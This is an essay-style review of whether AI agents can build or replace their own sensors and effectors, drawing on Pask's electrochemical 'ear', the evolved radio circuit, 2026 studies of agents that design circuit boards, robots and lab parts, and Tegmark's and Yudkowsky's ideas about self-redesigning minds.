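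Whether a sensor is new therefore depends on how an observer describes the system, much as Economos suspected of differences in kind. If the observer describes the racing game agent by the image patches that reach its model, the screenshots require no new category, because the model could always receive any picture, but if the observer describes it by the facts its inputs depend on, the car's position has to be added to the list. Similarly, a person with a Geiger counter can be described as hearing more clicks or as detecting radiation for the first time.

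Cariani argues that pure computation can recombine symbols but can't create new primitives, unless it has states that the observer can't see. To get beyond its own symbols, a computational system has to connect to people, to sensors and effectors in the outside world, or to continuous physical processes inside the machine. Bird and colleagues call the question undecided and controversial among researchers in artificial life.

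The answer matters less for AI agents than it might seem to. A model connected to nothing is arguably pure computation, but an agent's harness and users give it the connections that Cariani thinks a computational system needs. His argument is a reason to doubt that an AI could gain a new sense by thinking alone, but an agent has other ways to get one.

### Gordon Pask's ear

Cariani's main example of an artificial device that built its own sensors was invented in the 1950s by the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask. Pask wanted machines that could determine for themselves what to respond to. *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, by Bird and Di Paolo, traces how he arrived at the device.

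Pask placed small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and connected them to a limited supply of current. Iron came out of the solution where the current was strongest and formed a thread between electrodes. A thread conducts electricity better than the liquid, so it drew more current and lasted. Threads that carried no current dissolved in the acid. The threads competed for the limited current, and over time a stable network could form.

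The dish had a simple kind of memory. When Pask changed the distribution of current, a new network slowly replaced the old one, and when he changed it back, the old network tended to return. The longer a network had been stable, the faster it regrew.

One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and his collaborator Stafford Beer cut pieces out of the threads to see what would happen. The threads grew back. Pask then proposed a harder test, which was to see whether the dish would come to respond to sound if they rewarded it for doing so. The dish held liquid, so sound could in principle affect it. They hung a microphone out of a window over Baker Street in London to pick up the early morning traffic. Beer later recalled that Pask watched the dish and said, "It's growing an ear."

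The reward was extra current. It let more thread grow but did not determine where, so it would strengthen any structure that happened to respond in the right way. In later experiments, reported in 1958, Pask trained a dish to respond to a 50 hertz tone and then, with more training, to distinguish it from a 100 hertz tone. The training took about half a day. He also grew a dish that responded to magnetism and another that responded to differences in acidity.

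The evidence from the first night is thin. Beer could not remember exactly how they delivered the reward, and in the recollection Bird and Di Paolo quote, he doesn't explain how the sound got from the microphone to the dish. The threads did the sensing only if the sound reached them as vibration. If it arrived as an electrical signal, the microphone did the sensing, and the threads only adapted to a type of input they already had. The later experiments are better evidence, although telling two tones apart is a modest result for half a day's training. Bird and colleagues published photographs of a metal thread they grew in copper sulphate, but they do not report training one to respond to sound.

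Pask and Beer decided that the dish should respond to sound and what counted as a response. The structure that responded formed in the dish without anyone designing it.

### The evolved radio

The second example was an accident. Paul Layzell was trying to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady alternating signal. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor, but large capacitors are expensive to add to a chip, and Layzell wanted a design without any.

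He used an *evolvable motherboard*, a board with about 1,500 electronic switches that a computer can set in under a millisecond. The settings determine how the board's components, in this experiment ten transistors, are connected. A genetic algorithm, a search modelled on natural selection, generated settings at random, tried each on the real board and scored it. It then combined and mutated the better ones to make the next generation.

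Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, give the scoring rule:

score = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 hertz

score = a, if f is 60 hertz or below

Here a is the strength of the output and f is its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples taken within two milliseconds, and k is a scaling constant. The target frequency was 25,000 hertz. The ratio of the lowest sampled frequency to the highest rewards a steady signal. The cut-off at 60 hertz prevents the search from rewarding the 50-hertz hum of the British mains supply.

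Layzell included the term *a* because random networks of transistors almost never oscillate. Rewarding any strong output, even noise, gave the search a place to start. It also let a circuit score well by amplifying a signal from elsewhere.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored highly, but their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves that came from nearby computers and happened to be steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the board served as an aerial. They were connected to an open switch with a very high electrical resistance, which a circuit needs to pick up such faint signals.

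To support this explanation, Bird and Layzell note that the output voltage of many of the circuits rose when someone brought a hand near the board. That shows the circuits were sensitive to electrical influences around them, but not that the signal came from the computers. They don't mention, in either of their accounts, switching the computers off to see whether the signal disappeared. Their explanation is plausible, and they state it cautiously.

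Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. Some of the oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Some earlier circuits needed the oscilloscope that was measuring them, because it completed an electrical path. When the researchers replaced the transistors in a typical oscillator with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30%. A circuit that relies on whatever is in one room may not work in another. Bird and Layzell accept this drawback of an unconstrained search because tighter rules would make the circuits more reliable but would also rule out new sensors.

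Bird and Layzell think a device can build a new sensor only if it is in the physical world. To simulate a sensor, a programmer has to specify how each condition in the world affects it, so the programmer has already listed everything the sensor could detect. Nobody had listed radio waves, so a search inside a simulated laboratory would never have found them. Bird and Layzell also think the device's parts must have no fixed function and must react to many kinds of disturbance.

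### Old materials in new roles

Even in these examples, the new sensors relied on sensitivities that were already there. Metal tracks pick up radio waves in any laboratory, and vibration disturbs any dish of liquid. The sensitivity's effect on the output was new, and it earned a reward.

Natural evolution has worked in much the same way. A bone that once supported fish gills later propped up the jaw, and in land animals it came to carry vibrations to the inner ear. Bird and Layzell quote a textbook's summary: "Breathing aids have become feeding aids and finally hearing aids." Van Dijk and Polani, in *Informational drives for sensor evolution*, mention bats, which use hearing as a kind of sight.

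Whether a sensor is new or a new use of an old part depends on the level at which we describe it. At the level of materials, every new sensor is a new use of something. For the system as a whole, a sensor is new if the system's behaviour comes to depend on a feature of the world that it did not depend on before. Both an agent's screenshot script and a person's Geiger counter meet that standard.

Braccini (2024), in *Metasensor*, finds that engineers have done little to follow up Pask's work and the evolved circuits of the 1990s, mainly because most robots can't physically change their sensors. Researchers usually use a search to choose the number, position or range of sensors from a set that the designer supplies. One exception is a robot arm that reshapes its own working end by squeezing out a thermoplastic glue. Braccini treats the ability of artificial systems to evolve sensors as a matter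 of degree, which makes it harder to draw a sharp line between AI systems and people.

### The screenshot script and the Geiger counter

Cariani writes that "all technology is prosthesis", meaning that it extends abilities people already have. He includes telescopes and eyeglasses, but also writing, which extends memory, and vehicles, which extend the legs. If he is right, an agent's script and a person's Geiger counter belong in the same class. But that class would include all technology, so we learn very little from putting them both in it.

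His narrower definition is more useful because it excludes some technology. The gold rods that researchers attached to cells in the eyes of blind mice changed the receptors themselves. The projector that gave GLM-5.2 its vision added an input to the model. Neither device works through an unchanged sense, so the slogan is too broad.

The script and the Geiger counter both meet the narrower definition. The Geiger counter turns radiation into clicks that an unchanged ear can hear, and the script turns the state of a game into a picture for an unchanged image input. When the script also holds down a key to test whether the car turns, it makes an active measurement, like a geologist moving a Geiger counter around a rock to find the strongest source.

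| Case | New dependence on the world | Where the reading enters | What or who determined the form | Cariani's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a Geiger counter | Radiation | Ears or eyes, unchanged | People | Prosthesis |
| Agent with a screenshot script | The state of the game | Image input, unchanged | The agent, with other people's software | Prosthesis and active measurement |
| GLM-5.2 with a projector | The content of images | A new input to the model | Researchers | New sensing, but designed from outside |
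| Pask's dish | Sound, magnetism or acidity | The threads themselves | Growth under a reward | New sensor, with internalized sensing |
| Evolved radio | Radio waves | The circuit itself | A search under a scoring rule | New sensor |

Who made a device affects how much epistemic autonomy its user has, but it doesn't turn the device into a new sense. A defender of Siderite's argument might reply that the agent wrote its own script, whereas most people buy their Geiger counters. But Cariani anticipated machines that make their own prostheses and still called them prostheses. People also make their own, as Hans Geiger did when he built his counter.

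The agent showed some epistemic autonomy, because it chose what to look at and when, and its developers didn't have to foresee the choice. But it chose from known methods. Browsers can already take screenshots, and a programmer would expect a script to use that function. By Bird and Layzell's standards, the script is ordinary engineering, since each of its parts has a specified job. Pask's dish was much less capable, but nobody had specified in advance how it would detect sound.

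The comparison with AI agents favours people in one respect. The human body constantly makes new sensors, because its immune system keeps producing antibodies for substances it has never met, whereas no published agent has attached a new input to its own model. This is evidence against the idea that human bodies have a fixed set of sensors that people can only add to from outside. It doesn't make people better instrument makers, because antibodies are not tools, and people can't choose what their antibodies recognize or feel what they detect.

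### Does a prosthesis cost its user an old sense?

Cariani thinks that a person who uses a prosthesis exchanges existing "degrees of sensory freedom" for new ones. Someone using a Geiger counter, for example, gives up some ordinary hearing, because clicks no longer indicate ordinary events such as a closing latch. A new sensor with its own connection would not require this exchange.

On Cariani's account, people replace their senses, at least partly, for as long as they use a device. This conflicts with Siderite's premise that people only extend their senses while an AI can replace its own.

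A good objection to the idea of an exchange is that one sense can serve many instruments in turn. The person with the Geiger counter can switch it off and listen to a metal detector, then a heart monitor, then a friend, and still hear as well as before. It also doesn't matter much which sense receives the result. Morse code tapped on one fingertip could convey the reading of any instrument, though slowly.

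What a sense does limit is the rate. If a channel can carry C bits a second, and the instruments in use at some moment need r1, r2 and so on, then the user can follow them all only if

r1 + r2 + … + rn ≤ C

This does not limit how many instruments a person or an agent can use over a lifetime. The user does have to know which instrument each reading came from, but that takes very little information, since a 10-bit label can distinguish 1,024 instruments. The same is true of an AI model's inputs. A million-token input has room for roughly 800 screenshots, which could come from one instrument or from 800.

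The staircase lamp shows when sharing a channel lowers accuracy. Suppose the machine can take in only one bit a second, and somebody resets both switches at random every second. If the machine reads the first-floor switch, it can't also read the third-floor sensor, and its accuracy falls back to 50%. If the switches keep their positions for two seconds, the machine can read one, store the result and then read the other, which brings its accuracy back to 90% without an extra channel.

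Even when the switches change every second, a small device outside the machine could solve the problem by reading the first switch and the sensor, working out X1 XOR S and sending only the answer. The machine would then be right 90% of the time while receiving one bit a second. IceCube's filters do something similar on a large scale when they reduce a large number of pulses to a few graphs. But somebody has to know beforehand which combination matters, whereas a machine that received both readings could learn the rule itself.

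Cariani is therefore right that a prosthesis has a drawback, but it only takes up some of the user's sensory capacity while in use, and the user doesn't permanently give up a sense. For information, the main advantage of a sensor with its own connection is extra capacity. Capacity would also limit Braccini's proposed metasensor, an adaptable layer that would collect signals from many sensors and interpret them for an existing robot. If the robot has only light sensors, the metasensor must send it flashes of light. The robot could then respond to radio waves or heat, but no faster than its light sensors allow. Extra capacity doesn't help a user who can't interpret the signals.

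Siderite's contrast between extending and replacing fails on either view. People and agents both replace a sense if using an instrument means exchanging an old sense for a new one, and neither does if it means sharing a channel. They may still differ greatly in how much their channels carry and how quickly they can change what is connected, but those are differences of degree. The same would be true of an agent that designed a circuit board with a new detector on it, as long as the readings came back to the model as text or images.

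## What physical devices have AI systems designed and built?

By late 2026, the most complete piece of hardware an AI agent had made was a small circuit board, which it designed, built and tested without anyone touching the equipment. Other agents had designed robots that people then assembled by hand, and one had printed a missing part for a laboratory stirrer. These cases are a harder test of Siderite's argument than the racing game, where a new "eye" was only a short program. Somebody has to make a physical sensor or limb, and it has to work despite friction, heat and parts that don't quite fit.

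### A circuit board in 2 hours and 39 minutes

In *JARVIS* (2026), Zhou, Hong and colleagues describe an agent at the University of Georgia that uses the language model Claude Opus 5.5 for reasoning and runs a bench of standard machines. The bench has a robot arm with a camera and a 3D scanner on the wrist, a desktop printer that draws circuits in silver ink, and a machine that places electronic components. The agent tests boards with an oscilloscope and a real-time simulator, which sends signals into a board and records the output. The researchers supplied all of this equipment, and the agent wrote the programs that control it.

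A person asked the agent for a *notch filter*, a circuit that removes one frequency from a signal and leaves the rest. American mains electricity alternates at 60 hertz, or 60 times a second, and its hum gets into the signals from many sensors. The agent specified that the filter had to cut 60 hertz by at least 40 decibels, to a hundredth of its amplitude, and leave frequencies far from 60 hertz almost unchanged.

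JARVIS works in four stages.

1. It learns its machines. The agent keeps text files on what each machine is, how to connect to it, what its limits are and what has gone wrong with it. The language model remembers nothing between sessions, so these files serve as its long-term memory.
2. It builds a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the bench that runs the same control programs as the real one. The arm scans the bench from several directions, and the agent places a complete 3D model of each machine where the scanner found it.
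3. It designs the board and rehearses the whole job in the twin, including the arm's movements, the heating of the board, the time each step takes and the response of the circuit.
4. It builds the board, measures it, explains any departure from the design and draws an improved version.

For the filter, the agent chose a well-known circuit called a twin-T, which blocks the frequency

f = 1 / (2πRC)

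where R is the resistance and C the capacitance of its parts. With R = 26,400 ohms and C = 100 nanofarads, f is about 60.3 hertz.

The rehearsal exposed five faults before the agent had used any material. The most serious was in the test, which the agent had planned to run at 25 frequencies, none of them between 56.2 and 68.1 hertz, where the notch fell. The deepest reading would have been 29 decibels, so a correct board would have failed and the agent would have started to redesign a working circuit. To fix this, the agent added closely spaced measurements around 60 hertz.

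Another fault involved the small pattern that the printer draws before each print to get the ink flowing. In the twin, 120 of the pattern's 548 strokes crossed the circuit. The agent added two marks at the corners of the board, which made the printer draw the pattern on a bare area. The remaining faults concerned the alignment of the solder paste, a nozzle unsuited to the small capacitors, and the zone around the printer that the arm must avoid.

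The person then read the plan and typed one sentence of agreement. JARVIS carried out all 42 steps in 2 hours and 39 minutes with no further human input, although somebody stood by the emergency stop. Heating and cooling took 93 minutes, and the arm worked for 33. Two things went wrong. The printer did not recognize one of its tools, so the agent had the arm take the tool off and put it back. Later, a control in the printer's software stopped responding. The agent checked that the circuit was within 0.2 millimetres of its target and carried on.

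The finished board cut 60 hertz by 50.6 decibels, to about 1/340 of its strength, which easily meets the requirement. Another of the agent's checks allowed a 1 hertz signal to lose at most 0.6 decibels, but it lost 1.29, or about 14% of its strength. The board therefore failed under the agent's own rule, which required it to pass every check.

The agent traced the loss to the test equipment. At very low frequencies, the capacitors in a twin-T carry almost no current, and the signal reaches the output through two resistors of size R. If the instruments at the output have a combined resistance L, the fraction of the signal that gets through is roughly

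L / (L + 2R)

The agent had assumed that the resistance L was 909,000 ohms, which would let 94.5% of the low-frequency signal through. The measurements fitted a value of about 340,000 ohms, which lets 86.6% through. Current leaking across the board may explain the difference, but so may a resistance that the simulator's documentation lists and the agent had left out of its prediction. The agent proposed dividing every resistance by ten and multiplying every capacitance by ten. This would keep the notch at 60.3 hertz, because the product of resistance and capacitance stays the same, and would let 98.5% of the low-frequency signal through. The agent had drawn and rehearsed this second board but had not yet built it.

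This was a single run with a simple circuit of four resistors, four capacitors and six gold contacts. Zhou and colleagues compare the board to the work of a capable newcomer. Its traces turn at right angles where a professional would use 45-degree bends, some take detours, and the circuit was too sensitive to the load at its output. They think the agent's analysis has flaws too. Still, the agent went from a vague request to a nearly correct board in an afternoon and found a plausible reason for the board's main fault, which is a good part of what an electronics engineer does.

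The board is also a type of part found in sensing equipment, since power converters use such filters to measure small signals. But JARVIS did not use it to measure anything. After the test, the arm pushed the board out of its holder onto the table and loaded a blank one.

### Robots that worked only in simulation

JARVIS's twin lacked the resistance because a simulator contains only the effects somebody has put into it. *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such omissions matter for robots that AI agents design.

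Researchers asked four agents to design small robots to cross ten obstacles, such as a wall, a gap, a rope and a seesaw, each at three levels of difficulty. The agents ran on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. They could use motors and about 3,000 standard parts that fit toy bricks, and they also wrote the program for the motors. An agent had 30 simulated tries at each obstacle. If it failed, it got 30 more and could design one new type of part for a 3D printer. The researchers then built every successful design by hand and ran it on a real course. They built 135 robots in an estimated 240 hours.

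Before the main experiment, Nehme and colleagues built a simulator from public data about the parts. Fifteen robots passed in the simulator, but none crossed the real course in 44 attempts. Their tyres slipped, joints came apart and gears moved out of mesh.

Opus 5.5 then improved the simulator. At its request, the researchers made simple measurements, such as how much load a joint can take before it gives way. One type of pin held 4.5 newton-millimetres, while the simulator had used 24.5. The agent also compared videos of the real robots with their simulated runs and added missing effects, such as chains that skip and a battery supply that weakens under load.

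Nehme and colleagues define the gap between simulation and reality as the probability that a robot fails on the real course, given that it passed in simulation:

Δ = Pr(fails for real | passes in simulation)

For the first 15 robots, Δ was 1. With the improved simulator and new designs, it fell to 0.34.

| Level | Passed in simulation | Of those, crossed the real course | Share of tasks that ended in a working robot |
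|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 77% | 75% |
| 2 | 70% | 68% | 48% |
| 3 | 48% | 42% | 20% |

The last column is the product of the other two. Its results are less encouraging than the simulated results alone, especially at the hardest level, where only one task in five produced a working robot.

Video of the failures helped the agents fix most of them. At the first two levels, 18 robots had passed in simulation but failed in reality. Each agent watched its robot fail alongside the simulated run, and could correct its copy of the simulator before redesigning the robot. After one round, 5 of the 18 tasks lacked a working robot, and the share of simulated passes that also worked in reality rose from 73% to 93%. For example, Opus 5.5 saw one robot's spoked wheels spin uselessly against a bump. It lowered the simulated friction of the plastic from 0.39 to 0.30, which made the simulated robot fail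 in the same way. It then replaced the wheels with slower ones shaped like rotating legs, and the new robot crossed the bump.

The agents had already seen the course they were retested on, so the 93% measures how well they recover from a known failure. It doesn't show that their design for a different obstacle would work. Nehme and colleagues also did not separate the benefit of correcting the simulator from the benefit of seeing what had gone wrong.

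As with software tools, agents did much worse when they had only one try. With a single answer and no simulator, Opus 5.5 passed 20% of the easiest tasks and none of the harder ones. But trial and error was not enough without knowledge, since two ordinary search programs with the same parts and number of simulations as the agents passed no tasks. Opus 5.5 passed with its first idea in 57% of its runs, although it usually had to adjust the details.

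When the researchers asked for one robot that could cross all ten of the easiest obstacles, the best design crossed six. The obstacles require conflicting features, since a robot needs reach for the wall, a narrow body for the bridge, and a light body that can hang from the rope.

None of these robots has a sensor that guides it. Each one follows a timed list of motor speeds and will keep turning its wheels even if it has fallen over. Nehme and colleagues leave sensing designed by agents to future work. People, rather than the agents, started the robots, filmed them and judged the result. The agent that improved the simulator chose what to measure, which is some evidence of what Cariani calls epistemic autonomy, but it got the readings by asking people.

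### Robots that fight

In *ArtifactArena* (Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues, 2026), 21 models designed robots that fight on a raised ring 15 metres across. A robot loses if any part of it touches the floor below or if it stops moving for too long. Unlike a fixed obstacle, an opponent can exploit a robot's weaknesses. The standard also rises as better robots enter, so the test should stay difficult for longer than a fixed one.

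Tiwary and colleagues rate the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess. GPT-6 Astra's best robot scored 1,539 and Claude Fable 5.1's scored 1,310. On the usual Elo scale, a 229-point lead means winning about 79% of the time, counting a draw as half a win.

All the fights take place in a simulator, and after the failure of the first 15 RoboBuilder robots, there is little reason to assume the winners would work if built. The simulator also supplies everything a robot senses, sending more than 50 kinds of reading, including the opponent's position and the force of each contact, straight to the robot's control program. A model therefore has to decide how its robot should use this information but doesn't have to work out how to collect it.

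In one condition of *ArtifactArena*, a fixed program gave each model feedback on its design over ten rounds. In another, the model had a workspace where it could write its own tests. Of the 21 models, 15 produced their best robot with the fixed feedback. In the workspace, the strongest agents built practice opponents and programs to look for physical weaknesses, but these tests could mislead their search for a better design when they did not resemble the real tournament. JARVIS's first list of test frequencies had the same weakness. An agent that builds its own tests can be misled by them, and it may have no other way to discover the mistake.

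### A laboratory that made one of its own parts

*Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, running on GPT-6 Astra, that comes closer to equipping itself. The system usually builds less than its name suggests. In the real laboratories, people had already supplied the robots and nearly all the instruments. The system builds what connects them, including a digital twin, control programs, physical skills for the robots and the sequence of steps in an experiment. In simulation only, it has also designed layouts for whole laboratories and moved samples between floors of a building.

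The skills are the hardest part. In one case, a robot had to load a plate of samples into an instrument designed for human hands, which meant releasing a spring-loaded lock, pulling out a drawer and placing the plate to within a millimetre. The system tried different methods in the twin and then on the real robot, where cameras and force sensors guided the movements. Working out each movement afresh was too slow for chemistry, so the system saved successful sequences as scripts. These run without the language model and return control to it when something unexpected happens. The scripts are self-built in the same sense as the screenshot program.

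In the main experiment, the system made *quantum dots*, tiny crystals that glow under ultraviolet light. It issued 236 commands to a pipetting robot to fill the 96 small wells of a plate, then moved and sealed the plate in 19 robotic steps. A plate reader measured the glow for eight hours, and the system identified the brightest mixtures. On another platform, the system modelled how liquid travels through the tubing between pumps and a chemical reactor. It calibrated this model with sensors already on the tubes. In 12 tests of 5 to 10 minutes, its predictions of when the liquid would pass were off by less than 1.4 seconds.

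The system has made one physical part for its own use. People had designed LumaStir, a laboratory device that lights and stirs samples in small glass vials. The planned experiment required a holder to keep a vial upright in the device, but there was none. The system designed one with three openings and a base to fit an empty slot in the device, then printed it in plastic. It predicted where on the print bed the finished part would be and corrected the estimate with a camera on a robotic arm's wrist. The arm picked up the holder, lowered it into the slot, adjusted its angle and pressed it into place with the closed gripper. A second arm handed over a vial, and the first placed it in the holder. The system switched on the light and ran the stirring motor for a minute, and the researchers saw the liquid swirl.

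Here the same system designed, made, fitted and used a part. The part is modest, but neither JARVIS nor the agents in *RoboBuilder* completed all four steps.

Elsewhere in the study, the system lacked information it needed, but as with software, this need did not lead it to build a sensor. Cameras could not show whether a plate had touched the sides of a narrow slot, so precise insertion required readings from a force sensor that people had supplied. The cameras also could not show how deep a needle should go into a vial, so a human operator helped. Some devices failed without reporting an error, and the system then could not tell whether they had worked.

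### Agents that run other people's instruments

By contrast, the agents at AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, operate more than 20 types of instrument but have made none of them. The team's paper, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular operations*, appeared in *Nature* on 4 November 2026, according to Nakamura (2026) in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*.

In Shanghai Jiao Tong University's AutoDNA laboratory, a user types a request, and a group of AI agents searches the literature, chooses the chemicals, plans the procedure, writes the control code and analyses the results. According to *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, different instruments normally take different commands, so the researchers divided each instrument's abilities into small services. Each service has a plain-language description of what the instrument can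 do and a standard way to call it from code.

In its longest test, AutoDNA converted digital data into DNA's four-letter code, made the molecules, stored them, read their sequence and recovered the data without an error. This took 11,382 instrument operations, according to Nakamura. Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) adds that AutoDNA matched experts' yields in making DNA with enzymes, identified a cancer mutation and ran several procedures at once 3.2 times faster. The two chores left to humans are restocking supplies and servicing the machines.

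AutoDNA has a far wider range of sensors and effectors than JARVIS. Its sequencer reads the order of letters in a DNA molecule, which no human sense or model input can do directly. But people provided all of this equipment and wrote the descriptions that let the agents use it. The range of things an AI system can sense and do is therefore a poor guide to how much of its equipment it built.

### Instruments that software designs and people build

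Some AI programs have designed sensors, meaning new arrangements of measuring equipment. *Nature* published a review of this work on 2 September 2026. According to a summary by the news site Techno-Science, conventional software looks for the best settings for an experiment whose layout people have fixed, while the newer programs also choose the components, their positions and the connections between them. Physicists specify what the device must achieve and its constraints, and the program then tries a huge number of arrangements, usually in simulation.

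Researchers have used this method to design quantum optics experiments, particle detectors, neutrino antennas and gravitational-wave detectors. In several of the studies, the designs matched or outperformed those of human specialists. Techno-Science reports that some of the designs now exist in laboratories, but does not identify them. They are more likely to be tabletop optics experiments than gravitational-wave detectors, since today's gravitational-wave observatories have arms several kilometres long.

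These programs have gone furthest towards choosing how a device should sense, because they decide where the mirrors and light sensors go. They still choose among components whose behaviour physicists have written into the simulator, so they could hardly discover an effect missing from the simulator, as happened with the evolved radio. But they can use a known effect in a way nobody had thought of, and physicists sometimes have to study a successful design for a while before they understand why it works.

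Agents also help physicists with individual steps. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes six projects at the University of Maryland in which people directed the work. In one, an agent developed a published idea for a microwave waveguide, a structure that channels microwaves, into a design ready for manufacture. In another, an agent set up an uncalibrated magnetic resonance spectrometer, which uses defects in diamond as its sensor, until it could measure frequencies to about 1 hertz. The agent did more than read the sensor's output, because it made unusable equipment work, but it did not build the instrument.

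Zhou and colleagues compare JARVIS with ten earlier systems and credit only one of them, OptoMate, with fully building a device. OptoMate uses a language model and a robot to assemble optical equipment for a stated goal. Such equipment can be a measuring instrument, so a system like OptoMate could in principle assemble a sensor for its own experiments. Zhou and colleagues do not give *Self-Building Labs* the same credit because, they say, it produces chemical samples, though the vial holder is arguably a very simple device.

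### Who did what

The word "built" covers several jobs, and most of these systems did only some of them.

| Device | Who set the need | Who chose how it senses | Who designed it | Who made it | Who tested or calibrated it | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JARVIS's filter board | A person | It has no sensor | The agent | The agent, on supplied machines | The agent | Nobody so far |
| *RoboBuilder*'s robots | Researchers | They have no sensors to guide them | The agents | Researchers, by hand | Researchers, with agents studying the videos | Researchers |
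| *Self-Building Labs*' vial holder | Researchers set the experiment, and the system found that a part was missing | It has no sensor | The system | The system, on a supplied printer | The system checked the fit | The system |
| *ArtifactArena*'s robots | Researchers | Researchers, through the simulator | The models | Nobody | A simulator | Nobody outside the simulator |
| AutoDNA's instruments | People | People | People | People | People service them | The agents |
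| AI-designed physics experiments | Physicists | Physicists and the program | The program, within set limits | People, in some cases | Mostly simulation | Physicists, where the device exists |
| Reed and colleagues' spectrometer | Physicists | Physicists | People | People | An agent, under direction | Physicists and the agent |

People set the need in every row of the table, at least in outline. That alone doesn't count against the AI systems, because engineers usually work to someone else's brief too. It matters more that no system in the table chose a way of sensing, made the device and then used its readings. The systems that made physical objects made ones that don't sense, and people built the new sensors that programs designed.

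### Has any system added to its own senses or limbs?

Siderite's claim holds outside software only if an AI makes a device and then senses or acts through it. The vial holder comes closest to meeting this condition. It can reasonably be called a new part of an effector, because it let the system light and stir a sample that the system could not otherwise have held in place, though the motor, the lamp and both arms were already there. It was not a sensor, because it gave the system no new readings.

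If a chemist printed the same holder for the same stirrer, people would say that the chemist had made a machine part, not grown a limb. The same applies to the AI system.

JARVIS is a second candidate. Zhou and colleagues mention that the agent designed the bench's fixtures, the holders for boards and tools that it relies on in every run. Some of these are aluminium, and the bench's machines print ink and place components, so a person or workshop presumably made them. In that case, the agent designed part of its equipment and people built it, much as the researchers built the robots in *RoboBuilder*.

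JARVIS also uses its arm to change the printer's tool head eight times for each board, switching between a probe that measures the height of the surface by touch and two heads that dispense ink and solder paste. The manufacturer supplied all three heads and expects the owner to change them by hand, so the agent has automated a job that people already do. The exchange looks a little like the replacement of senses and limbs that Siderite describes, since the printer's sensor comes off and an effector goes on in its place, but the agent's own cameras, arm and model stay the same throughout.

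A clearer case of an AI system building its own equipment may not be far off. JARVIS found that its test instrument was drawing too much current from the board, and it decided to change the board. An engineer might instead have built a *buffer*, a small amplifier that sits between the two and draws almost no current, and kept it for later tests. If JARVIS did that, it would have designed and made a lasting part of its own measuring equipment. Unlike the filter, a buffer needs a power supply, and JARVIS had not yet built that kind of circuit, but the job is otherwise close to what it has already done.

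The buffer would show that an agent can physically build part of a sensor for its own use. It would still be part of a prosthesis in Cariani's sense, because the model would receive the reading through its existing text input.

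## What could an AI do with replaceable senses and limbs that people with instruments cannot?

Even the most capable systems described so far added only a part or two to equipment that people had supplied, but Siderite's argument can still rest on what an AI could do. In the most ambitious version of the claim, an AI could replace all its sensors and effectors, copy the new set to other *instances* (running copies of the same model), and undo the change if it worked badly. A surgeon who replaced someone's hands with nanoneedles could not copy them to another person overnight or put the old hands back.

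An AI with replaceable senses and limbs might sense and make only what people with instruments eventually could, but sooner, at lower cost, or in many places at once.

### Tegmark's stages of life

The physicist Max Tegmark gave the best-known version of this idea in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. In an excerpt published in Scientific American as *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, he defines life broadly as a process that can keep its complexity and replicate. He sorts living things by how much of themselves they can design. Their *hardware* is the matter they are made of, and their *software* is the knowledge and algorithms they use to process what they sense and decide what to do.

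- *Life 1.0* evolves both. Many bacteria have a sensor for sugar and swim with tiny propellers, which they reverse when the sugar level falls. An individual bacterium can't learn a different rule.
- *Life 2.0* evolves its hardware but designs much of its software. People belong here because they learn. Tegmark estimates that the connections in a human brain store about 100 terabytes and human DNA only about a gigabyte, so nobody could be born speaking English.
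- *Life 3.0* designs both. Tegmark wrote that many researchers thought AI might bring it about this century.

Tegmark calls the boundaries between his stages of life slightly fuzzy. Mice might count as 1.1. People might count as 2.1, because they can fit themselves with artificial teeth, knees and pacemakers but can't grow ten times taller or get a brain a thousand times bigger. His use of decimals suggests that he sees redesigning one's own body as a matter of degree.

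His numbering also depends on where the body ends. A pacemaker raises the score, but a telescope apparently doesn't, and he lists being unable to enjoy spaceflight without a spacecraft as a biological limit. If external devices counted, people would have been redesigning their hardware since the first stone tools. If they don't, JARVIS's circuit board and the vial holder don't count either, and an agent's hardware is presumably the chips it runs on, which it did not design. Under either rule, current agents have no better claim than people to be Life 3.0.

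The economist Robin Hanson makes a more basic criticism in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, on Overcoming Bias: the book "says little about redesigning hardware", although that ability is supposed to define Life 3.0. It centers on a scenario in which an AI quickly redesigns its own software. In the opening story, a system rewrites itself four times in five hours and becomes superhuman at programming AI systems.

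Hanson doubts that any simple, undiscovered software design would allow this. The closest precedent he can think of is early humans gaining the ability to talk, reason and copy each other's behaviour, and they still took roughly a million years to dominate the planet. Even if Tegmark is right about software, his scenario is weak evidence for replaceable limbs, because a rewritten program can run at once but a new hand has to be built first.

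### A sense for program code

An older text, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), supports Siderite less directly than it first seems to. Its list of advantages that other minds could have over human ones begins with "new sensory modalities", but a modality in this sense is a part of the mind that specializes in one type of information, as the visual system does for what the eyes take in, rather than a sensor.

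An AI might, for example, have a sense for program code. Human programmers have no such sense, so they have to work out what a computer's low-level instructions do by abstract reasoning, with help from other programs. Yudkowsky thinks this is one reason software is so fragile. A mind that perceived code directly might notice a bug as easily as people notice a crooked picture, and might program better than people do even if its general intelligence were fairly primitive.

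The same list includes the ability to "add and absorb new hardware". This refers to computing power, though it too sounds like Siderite's claim. An AI project that got more funding could buy hundreds of times as many processors, whereas the computing power of a person's brain has a fixed upper limit.

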